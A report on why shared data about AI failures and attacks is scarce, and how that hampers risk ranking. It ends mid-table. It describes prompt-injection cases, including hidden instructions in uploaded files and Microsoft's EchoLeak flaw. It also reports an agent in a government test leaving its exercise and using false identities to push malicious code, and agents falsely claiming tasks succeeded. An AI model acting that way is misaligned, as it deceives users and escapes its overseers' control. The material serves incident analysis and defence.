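# Why there is so little shared data on real-world AI failures and attacks, and how this hinders the ranking of risks

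## What an AI incident is, and who holds the records of it

Organisations that use artificial intelligence have to decide which of its risks to guard against first, but they have little data to base that decision on. A security manager may have ten AI risks on her list and a budget for three defences. For example, the company's chatbot may promise customers a discount that does not exist. Staff may paste confidential contracts into an outside tool. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with the accounts and tools people give it, may delete the wrong records, or a stranger may trick it into paying out money. To choose among the risks, she wants to know how often each one happens at companies like hers and what it costs when it does, but she will find no figures she can trust.

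She will find news stories, vendors' surveys and forecasts. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a 2026 conference that internal policy violations and misguided AI behaviour, rather than malicious attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. Even if this prediction about the mix of causes came true, she would still not know how many such transactions to expect.

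Some of the records that would help her do exist, but they are held in data silos, stores of records that people outside one organisation or department cannot see or combine with their own.

### Incidents, near misses, hazards, vulnerabilities and attacks

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use directly or indirectly led to harm. For example, a traffic camera in the UK misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an uninvolved person. The case appears in *When it comes to AI incidents*, a blog post on the AI site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

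A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, set AI agents a cybersecurity exercise. One agent left the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the maintainer refused and that investigators found no resulting harm. Agents took unauthorised actions of some sort in 10 of the 122 test runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often products on sale would do the same.

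A hazard is broader than an incident and includes any event or ongoing circumstance that could plausibly lead to one. A shop that lets its AI agent pay refunds with no upper limit has a hazard even before anything goes wrong.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The shop's agent would have one if it also obeyed instructions in files that customers upload. An AI attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, reveal data or give access it should not give. An attacker could target the shop's agent with a prompt injection, which hides instructions in text an AI system reads, such as an uploaded file, so that the system follows them. An attack that does harm is also an incident. For example, someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent send 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet.

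The bodies that collect reports define an AI incident differently, and they disagree most on whether it requires harm. *Name it to tame it*, another post on the OECD's site, explains that the organisation's experts deliberated for over 18 months and decided that it does. The event must have led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have caused such harm but did not is classed as a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event", as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The drafters of a forthcoming international standard started from the OECD's reporting framework, but they define an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", with a note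 that this covers near misses, according to Garris in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*.

The OECD would therefore class the attempt on the open-source project as a hazard, while the other two would class it as an incident, so the number of incidents counted in a year depends on who counts them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that there is also no agreement on how to count a failure that repeats, so harm from one model spread over many people or many separate deployments could be one incident or many.

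Older industries have long recorded near misses. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the Basel II banking rules treat them as an input to risk management, and international aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Why safety teams and security teams classify the same event differently

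Two teams in the same company may file one event under different names, or one of them may not file it at all. A safety team asks who was harmed, how badly, and how to prevent it from happening again, while a security team looks at the system and the person trying to break it. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, in *Position*, adopt the existing cybersecurity definition of a security incident as an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information stays away from people with no right to it, integrity means that the system is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can use it on demand. A break-in that hurts nobody is therefore an incident, but the traffic camera's mistake falls outside AI security as Bieringer and colleagues use the term, because no attack caused it.

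The OECD.AI post illustrates the split between accidental failures and attacks with a camera that recognises faces. If the software systematically fails to identify people with certain facial features as human, the harm to them is unintended. People may also alter their features on purpose to evade the same camera when it guards a house. To deal with that, the manufacturer has to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it, and which other products contain the same component. The OECD's reporting framework has 29 fields, and Bieringer and colleagues point out that none of them covers the attacker or their ability to exploit a weakness.

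Security teams want those details because they have to decide whom to tell about a weakness. If attackers already know of it, the company may as well announce it widely so that everyone can defend themselves, but if hardly anyone knows, an announcement before the repair is ready mostly helps attackers. A report that describes only the harm gives no basis for that decision. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that attempts to adapt existing reporting schemes to AI security are "doomed to fail". That seems too strong, because they argue from what the forms leave out and do not test an adapted form. *When it comes to AI incidents*, whose writers also worked on the Bieringer paper, makes a milder proposal, to extend the OECD framework with extra fields for security cases.

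In October 2026 three US agencies added a category that fits neither team's habits. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. (The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity the system is the target. Actions that result from a prompt injection do not qualify, because the agencies treat them as instructed by the attacker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the three, is considering a similar division in its general guidance on incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI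 Incident-Response Road Map*.

All of these classifications depend on the cause of the incident. When an agent gives out customers' addresses, the correct label depends on whether somebody tricked it, and nobody knows that on the day it happens. Finding out requires evidence, much of which belongs to other companies.

### One failure and six sets of records

Suppose a furniture retailer puts an AI customer-service agent on its website. The retailer is the deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use in its own work or products. The agent runs on a language model from a provider, an organisation that develops an AI system or model and supplies it to others. A component supplier sells the connector through which the agent reads uploaded files, looks up orders and issues refunds. Before launch, the retailer paid an evaluation contractor, a firm that tests AI systems for others, to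 try to make the agent fail. An insurer covers the retailer against cyber losses, and a regulator supervises how it handles personal data.

Over one weekend, the agent refunds 340 orders that nobody returned and includes another customer's address in eleven replies. This has at least three possible explanations. A customer may have uploaded a delivery note containing hidden instructions. The provider updated the model on the Friday, and the new version may misread the returns policy. Or the connector may have fetched the wrong customers' files.

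| Party | What it is likely to hold | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Refunds, complaints, chat transcripts, audit logs of its own accounts | What changed in the model; whether other shops had the same trouble |
| Provider | Model version and update date, the agent's recorded steps, alerts from safety filters | Which refunds were wrong and what they cost |
| Component supplier | A log of the files and customer records that the connector passed on | What the agent did with them |
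| Evaluation contractor | Test results from before the launch, including any injection that worked | Anything that happened afterwards |
| Insurer | The claim, the sum and perhaps an investigator's report | Losses too small to claim |
| Regulator | A notice about the eleven addresses, if the law requires one | The refunds and most of the technical record |

If the delivery note caused the incident, the supplier's log contains its text, the contractor's test results may have contained the warning for months, and the retailer's accounts show the cost. The retailer cannot tell from its own records whether it suffered an attack or a malfunction, so it doesn't know whether to spend money on screening uploads or on testing each model update.

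Real deployments divide the evidence in a similar way. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, while the customer keeps the audit logs of its identity, cloud and software services, according to an executive of the security firm Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. His firm works in this field, but a NIST exercise in May 2026 drew similar comments from more than 400 people in government, industry and research. They observed that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they wanted contracts requiring vendors to notify customers of incidents and supply evidence. Sidhu and colleagues state that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm.

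Insurers receive claims from many companies, but they do not yet have an overview of AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk from AI agents as "largely unpriced and invisible", because most of it lies inside cyber and liability policies that never mention AI. The paper urges insurers to build a shared incident database and to require a structured forensic report before settling major claims. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would gain from a larger market, but several co-authors come from established insurers and brokers, which have less reason to publicize gaps in their own knowledge.

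Regulators have made little more progress. In the United States, a presidential task force was still discussing national standards for developers' incident reports on 12 November 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies themselves decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out of its limits. Laws in the European Union and California require reports, but only for narrow classes of serious events, and would probably not cover the furniture retailer's case.

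### Depth and breadth

Evidence about AI failures rarely has both depth and breadth. Some of it consists of detailed records of one organisation's systems, which show what the AI agent read, which tools it used, which settings applied and what losses resulted. The rest consists of reports that cover many organisations in little detail, such as the entries in a public database.

In-depth records let the retailer explain its bad weekend, provided the logs survive and somebody can assemble them. Those conditions are hard to meet. NIST (2026) studied how organisations monitor AI systems after release, through three workshops and a literature review. According to ExecutiveGov, the problems it found include fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure and few mechanisms for sharing incident information. Even a perfect log from one retailer would not show whether the weekend was a rare event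 or something that happens to every shop with such an agent.

Breadth helps with that question up to a point. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that incident databases show what happened, to whom and with what consequences, whereas lists of vulnerabilities describe only what might happen. But a newspaper's account of the retailer's trouble would probably report only that a chatbot gave away money and leaked addresses. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), none of four well-known public collections requires an entry to state the mechanism of an agent's failure. From an entry that omits it, the security manager with three defences to buy would learn that this can happen, but not which defence would have prevented it.

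She would not learn how likely it is, either. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, the amount of use over which they could have occurred, and news reports seldom give the exposure. Public collections also suffer from reporting bias, which arises when some kinds of incident are more likely than others to be recorded. She needs detailed, comparable records from many organisations, which would require companies to share their data.

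People who work in AI security say they want incident information to be shared, though the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by the research institute RAND and the security company Irregular, ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance among AI security priorities. Five interviews helped the team draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants from industry, government and civil society then added to the list and scored the projects for importance from 1 to 5, and seven other experts estimated the effort. The team converted the importance scores to a steeper scale, on which a 4 counts as 10 and a 5 as 100, and averaged them.

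The proposal in second place, with 46.75 points, was narrower. It recommended that governments share intelligence about threats with AI companies. A proposal for a body to share incidents across industry and government came seventh, with 37.89. One example of such a body is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership organisation through which companies in one sector exchange information about threats and incidents. Recommendations for incident-reporting protocols scored 32.50 and missed the top ten for importance. Gekker and colleagues merged all three into one priority, which kept the highest of the three ranks. The order could also easily have been different, because so few people scored the proposals. Participants could leave a proposal unscored, and the ISAC proposal could average 37.89 on this scale only if nine of the fourteen scored it. If one of those nine had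 given it a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by ten points, moving it from seventh place to first.

The paper discloses commercial interests. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it, and Irregular's researchers helped design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with these interests in mind. According to the disclosure, the two firms' business would benefit from the recommendations on testing, audits, standards, investment partnerships and controls on agents. Incident sharing is not on that list, so the conflict probably matters less for this ranking than the small number of people behind it.

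## How AI failures go unnoticed or unrecorded inside an organisation

An organisation can share only the incidents that it has noticed and recorded. Before the furniture retailer can tell anyone about its weekend of wrong refunds, someone has to notice the errors, trace them to the AI agent, open a record and save the evidence. Some failures are lost at each step, and nobody can count them later.

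### Failures that look like success

Failures in ordinary software are often obvious because a program crashes, a page does not load, or an error code sets off an alarm. In a silent failure, an AI system produces plausible but wrong output without any such signal.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that confirms a changed booking and a refund of $686 when the airline's database contains neither. To measure how common this is, the researchers ran agents on a test suite of everyday app tasks and checked the final state of the database instead of relying on the agents' reports. Among agents designed to announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success.

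The trouble can also start outside the agent. Agents usually get information through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Suppose the retailer's agent requests orders marked "sent back", but the order system only accepts "returned". The system may reply with an empty list instead of an error, and the agent then tells the customer that no return exists.

*SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) sent 219 deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. The services returned a proper error in all 111 cases where a request broke a rule that a machine could check, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where only the written documentation stated the rule. Li and Guo then gave twelve AI models ordinary tasks that depended on these services. The models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they wrongly told the user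 that there was nothing to find, and in 12% they made up a figure. Adding the permitted words to the machine-readable specification removed the problem. Li and Guo have an interest in that remedy because they both work for Monid, which publishes such specifications and whose platform carried the requests.

Other tests also found many silent failures. In *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested systems of several agents, about 75% of failures were silent and were found only when someone inspected the output by hand. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of agents on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which passing tests hid a security flaw. The retailer cannot use any of these figures to estimate how often its own agent fails silently, because they come from test settings and some are shares of failures while others are shares of all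 runs.

### Who notices, and how late

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a live personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs for eight weeks, and described 22 incidents in which it failed while every automatic indicator looked healthy. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the system saved the error messages where a language model's research notes should have been. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as a routine news digest.

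The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. These failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was an ordinary fault in which the operating system blocked a backup to an external disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

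Wu owns the system, and an AI model helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. The study covers only failures that the tests had missed, so it was bound to make the tests look weak. It also leaves out failures that were still unnoticed when it ended, so 60 days is not an upper limit.

Large companies with professional monitoring have a milder form of the same problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

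These figures are old, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview at the time. Most of the serious incidents involved slow services or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, and Chen and colleagues note that users often report such incidents. The share of incidents that people discover may therefore be higher than 38.3% for wrong answers alone.

A company can use a second AI model to judge whether an AI agent succeeded, but the judge may also make mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges treated confident wording as evidence of success in one test suite and long sequences of actions as evidence in another.

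Arithmetic can provide a more reliable check. Returned and unreturned orders should add up to the total number of orders, so a mismatch shows that an API has given a wrong count. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a tool built on such rules. When a quarter of the API responses were faulty, 3.3% of the tool's answers were wrong, against about 25% with no protection. However, the tool answered only 67% of the tasks, because it declines to answer when a check fails. More checks also mean more alerts for people to investigate, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that this burden may grow as AI systems expand.

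### Recognising that AI was involved

When an AI system issues a wrong refund, the support clerk who notices may reverse it, apologise and close the case as a billing error. Unless she asks who or what issued the refund, the company will have no record of an AI incident. Some companies may not know that they use AI. Consultants interviewed five client firms in insurance, banking and media for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), and found that some were unaware of AI in their own operations. The sample was very small, and companies have adopted a great deal of AI since then.

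More recent interviews suggest that staff still find AI failures hard to identify. *XAgen* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who worked with AI agents at one multinational company. All described a steep learning curve, and difficulty using the interfaces and logs was a recurring complaint. One said of an agent that "it will basically keep doing it, even though nothing went right." *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models, including designers, engineers and marketing staff. They have to assess qualities that are often hard to define, such as whether a summary is good enough. Without an agreed standard, it is unclear which poor answers somebody should record as failures.

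Security staff and machine-learning staff may each lack the other's knowledge. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. The researchers introduced five risks of language models, including made-up information and declining performance over time, in case participants did not have them in mind. They decided to do this when designing the interviews, so it is only weak evidence of what participants knew. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a study with 83 participants, found that machine-learning practitioners had little awareness of security.

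Staff can also blame the AI model for a fault that lies elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe worn-out processors that made a service return gibberish. A user would see the same gibberish whether the cause was the hardware, a wrong setting or a bug in the code.

### One event in five ticket systems

The furniture retailer could end up with several hundred records of the weekend's events, none of which describes an AI incident, if each department has its own ticket system and categories and there is no shared case number. Customer support might log 340 refund queries, while the security team opens a ticket for disclosed personal data and the machine-learning engineers open one for a drop in the agent's accuracy. The legal department might start a file on the eleven customers whose addresses leaked, and procurement might record a complaint against the supplier of the connector.

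There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, because the interviews above are about building, testing and securing AI systems. The closest evidence comes from Microsoft, which records its cloud incidents in a central database with a field that names the affected service. Chen and colleagues could not rely on that field to find every generative AI incident, because teams responsible for other services had handled some of them, so they also searched the incident titles for words such as "GPT" and "LLM". This search would miss an incident that another team had handled under a title like "timeouts in west region". A company whose departments keep separate incident databases would have to repeat the search in each one.

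Tickets also take longer to reach the right team when a person reports the problem. Microsoft's staff reassigned 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected. Generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to resolve, compared with 0.65 for other incidents. Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the actual durations or the number of incidents.

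Some events never get a full record because company rules do not require one. In Wu's system, crashes that raised an alarm were routine work and received no written analysis. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that companies decide in advance how to document incidents and who is responsible when an AI system becomes less safe. For the retailer, that would mean making one person responsible for connecting the support queries with the security ticket.

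### Behaviour that does not repeat and actions that nobody can trace

Engineers usually confirm a fault by making it happen again, but this often fails with a language model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a document from the makers of a recording tool for agents, sums up an engineer's complaint as "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer. The provider may also have changed the model since the failure.

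A provider can serve different versions of a model under the same name, so the name alone does not identify the model. The audit tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider returned. It also saves the full text the model received at each step, so that researchers do not have to guess from the final answer what information the agent had.

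Companies also need to know which copy of an agent acted. If the retailer runs ten copies under one account, its payment log may show that "the refund agent" paid a customer, but not which copy did so or in which conversation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving every copy its own lasting identifier and logging each action and each message between agents.

Even with good logs, an investigator may not be able to tell why an agent acted. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is a forensic study of OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Wu's system also uses. An investigator can often use the session records to trace a user's request through the agent's written reasoning to the action it took. The study classifies actions as directly instructed, based on an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or of unknown origin.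 Because the model's choices are partly random, even a complete copy of its inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation.

### The evidence an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest proposal for what records companies should keep. It adapts methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation, where an accident is treated as the end of a chain of causes, and sorts the causes into three groups.

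System factors are design and development choices that make an agent more likely to fail. They include the training data and human feedback, the training method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together.

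Contextual factors are conditions that trigger a failure in a particular use. The task may be unclear, a tool may be unavailable or have more access than it needs, or the information given to the system may be false or contain a prompt injection. For example, an AI support agent that usually looks up a customer's orders may give generic advice whenever the order system limits its requests.

Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, without assuming that an agent has a humanlike mind. In their example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand that subscriptions need repeated billing, choose a less secure form for card details, or leave out error-handling code.

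This division helps because different people can fix different causes. A developer can improve the filter for hidden instructions, while a deployer can stop the agent from visiting untrusted websites. Investigators need three kinds of evidence to find out which causes apply.

| Evidence | What the incident report should include | What companies should keep for investigators | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
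| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and scaffolding, including written reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers | Shows what the agent received and did, and whether outside text diverted it |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Training and test documents, a log of changes to each version, and a secure way to run the same version again | Shows whether an update caused the fault and allows a reconstruction |
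| Tool information | Each tool's version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent asked the tool to do, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after | Shows whether a tool failed or had too much access |

To choose between its explanations, the retailer would need the activity logs to check the delivery note, the provider's change log to check Friday's update, and the tool information to check the connector.

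Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it, so under the earlier definition EchoLeak was a vulnerability rather than an incident, but explaining it would require the same evidence as explaining an incident.

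Public information supports only a partial explanation. Among the system factors, the scaffolding did not block the malicious email or stop the confidential reply, but outsiders do not know how it worked. The main contextual factor was that Copilot had access to an inbox where strangers could place text, though it is unclear which wordings would have succeeded. The cognitive error may have been one of understanding, if Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden command from the user's request, or one of decision-making, if it distinguished them and followed the command anyway. These errors might need different fixes.

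To decide between them, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, and Copilot's output and written reasoning. They would also need documents describing the defences before and after Microsoft's repair, to judge whether the repair removed the cause or only stopped one version of the attack. The written reasoning would not be conclusive, because a model's stated reasons do not always match the process that produced its answer.

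Ezell and colleagues work through only one case, EchoLeak, at length, so it is not yet clear how often their list would lead investigators to the right cause. Wu would also have every report state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved a change and which risks managers had accepted. If the retailer's managers had agreed to let the agent pay refunds with no upper limit, logs of the agent's behaviour would not show why.

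### The objection that full logs are costly and invasive

Companies have good reasons not to keep all of this. Storage costs money, although Ezell and colleagues give no figure. The retailer's logs would also contain names, addresses and complaints, which a thief could steal all at once. Removing the names may not be enough to prevent harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

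Ezell and colleagues reply that companies can keep complete logs for a short period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. This works only if somebody notices the failure before the log is deleted. A 30-day log would not have reached back to the start of Wu's 60-day backup failure, though most cases of Wu's system making up information were discovered within days. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs for longer where mistakes are more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent can spend money, which would cover the retailer's refund agent.

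Another option is to remove sensitive content and keep the rest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct security events without unnecessary personal details. This is difficult with prompt injections, because the attack may be inside the customer's own message or file, which a privacy filter would be most likely to delete. Some customers also have agreements that the provider will store none of their data except what the law requires. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible.

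Privacy is a strong objection to storing every conversation for years, but a much weaker one to recording the model version, the time of each action, the name of the tool and which copy of the agent acted. These records take up little space and reveal little about customers. With them alone, the retailer could check whether the wrong refunds began straight after Friday's update and whether they all came from one copy of the agent. It would still need the text of the delivery note to find out whether somebody had attacked it.

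## Why organisations keep their incident records to themselves

Suppose the furniture retailer kept good logs and found the cause of its bad weekend. A customer had uploaded a delivery note with hidden instructions, and the refund agent followed them. If the retailer told other shops that use the same connector, they could protect themselves. But the retailer's lawyer would probably advise it to stay silent, and that may be sound advice for the retailer.

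### When sharing pays

A company that considers only its own interest shares a record if it expects the benefit to itself, b, to be greater than the harm, c. The harm includes possible lawsuits, lost customers, questions from regulators and any help the record gives to rivals. Sharing the record also benefits other organisations by an amount B, so organisations as a whole gain if b + B is greater than c. The company therefore keeps a record private, even though sharing it would be better overall, whenever c is greater than b but smaller than b + B.

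The following example uses invented numbers. Ten retailers each have one AI incident a year, and a report on one incident would save each of the other nine retailers $5,000. The retailer that writes the report gets advice worth $3,000 on its own case. It pays a lawyer $4,000 to check the text and expects to lose $6,000 in sales. It also runs a 1% risk of a lawsuit costing $1 million, which adds $10,000 and brings its expected cost to $20,000. The table shows what one retailer gains or loses in a year.

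| | The other nine share | The other nine withhold |
|---|---|---|
| This retailer shares | Gains $28,000 | Loses $17,000 |
| This retailer withholds | Gains $45,000 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, the retailer is $17,000 better off if it withholds. If all ten withhold for this reason, they gain nothing, although each could have gained $28,000. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making one. A larger group would not solve the problem. An eleventh retailer would add $5,000 to what each member can receive, but withholding would still save each one $17,000.

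The example assumes that a retailer can read the others' reports without submitting any of its own. If the group shut out retailers that report nothing, a retailer would gain $28,000 by sharing and nothing by withholding, which is why Gekker and colleagues suggest tying access to contributions.

### Models of security information sharing

Sharing can break down even when it costs nothing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that spend money on security to make a breach less likely. Each firm wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss from a breach. The firms first announce what fraction of their security information they will share, then decide how much to spend. In the simplest version, if one firm shares half of its information, each dollar it spends protects the other firm as much as 50 cents of the other firm's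 own spending.

Suppose two firms would each spend $100,000 on protection if neither shared. If both share half, each spends $66,667 under the model's formula. Half of the partner's spending supplies the other $33,333 of protection, so both firms are as safe as before and pay a third less. Now suppose the first firm stops sharing and the second continues. The second firm must again spend $100,000. Half of that still protects the first firm, which now needs to spend only $50,000 and so saves another $16,667. Gordon and colleagues conclude that zero sharing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone.

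This theoretical result fits some AI records better than others. If the retailer shares a filter that catches hidden instructions, a rival may well spend less on building its own. If the retailer only reports that an attack happened, the rival may become worried and spend more. Gordon and colleagues propose that a sharing body pay each firm a fixed subsidy and charge it for its partner's breach losses. The body would have to verify those losses, which companies prefer to keep private.

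Their model also leaves out the possibility that one firm wins customers when the other has a breach. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) include this possibility in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, a firm that shares more runs a greater risk that news of its breaches will leak and drive customers away, but customers may also trust a firm more if it works with others on security. The firms share some information, but never all of it, if sharing raises customers' trust, and none if sharing lowers it. They stop short of sharing everything because the model assumes that the first pieces of information a firm shares attract more demand than they drive away, while the last pieces drive away more than they attract.

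For AI, that assumption probably holds for some customers but not others. A bank buying an AI agent may ask whether the vendor exchanges incident reports with other companies, but few people buying a sofa would ask this of a furniture shop that uses AI. If the model is right, AI providers with business customers should be more willing to share than ordinary deployers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* names similar motives, including free riding, reluctance to help competitors, and fear of harming sales and the share price. The last fear has some support, because Gordon and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Campbell and others which found that some security breaches significantly reduced companies' market value. A confidential report would reduce market value only if it leaked.

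### Liability, privilege, contracts, antitrust, trade secrets and attackers

Documented cases support two of the reasons given for keeping incident records private, which are legal liability and the risk that leaks will help attackers. Sources mostly assert, rather than show, that contracts, antitrust law and trade secrets keep AI records private. Legal privilege is an established protection, but its effect on AI records is hard to measure.

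US securities law gives companies a reason to be careful about partial admissions. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that investors cannot sue over pure silence under one of the main anti-fraud rules, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened may be misleading investors. The SEC settled such charges with Altaba (formerly Yahoo), Facebook and the publisher Pearson, and Facebook paid $100 million. These cases concerned data breaches and misuse of user data, but a lawyer could reasonably draw the same lesson about AI failures.

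Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and often documents prepared for a lawsuit, from a legal opponent. If the retailer's lawyer commissions the investigation of the refunds, privilege may cover the report. Sharing the report with other shops could end that protection, so the retailer has a reason to restrict the document that would help them most. Because such reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily count the AI investigations withheld this way.

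Gekker and colleagues list contracts and antitrust concerns as barriers to sharing incident records, but give no cases or figures. Contracts could prevent sharing if, for example, the connector's supplier saw the same attack at forty shops but a confidentiality clause with each shop forbade it to warn the others.

Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, so retailers that meet to discuss refunds might worry that a regulator would suspect them of coordinating prices or returns policies. The Congressional Research Service calls such legal risks "perceived". That word seems right for the delivery note attack, since the retailers could discuss it without mentioning prices, but a perceived risk can still be enough to stop a cautious company from sharing.

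The evidence that companies value their trade secrets is stronger than the evidence that they withhold incident records to protect them. In its rules for outside bug hunters, Google states that AI models often include sensitive intellectual property, such as their architecture (quoted in Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). The system prompts and scaffolding that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep for investigators could also be valuable to a competitor.

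The fear that sharing incident records will teach attackers has a factual basis, though the evidence is old. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two episodes involving CERT, a US centre that collected reports of security weaknesses. In January 2003 the security company NGSS accused CERT of passing its reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and later broke off contact. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

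Publishing the details of a flaw safely may be harder for AI than for ordinary software. Companies that find a flaw in ordinary software can wait until they have repaired it before they publish. But Google says it may be impossible to fully prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A company that never expects to complete the repair has no obvious date after which it can safely publish the details.

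### What companies disclose to investors

Companies registered with the SEC must describe in public filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to test whether companies had warned of the kinds of AI harm that later occurred.

The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. It also used 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, then classified passages about AI in the filings by the same types. A human coder agreed closely with the model on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

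For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company's filings already mentioned that type of risk when the incident began. They then checked whether the next regular filing mentioned it, or whether the company had reported the incident itself. Most of the other incidents involved no company registered with the SEC.

| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
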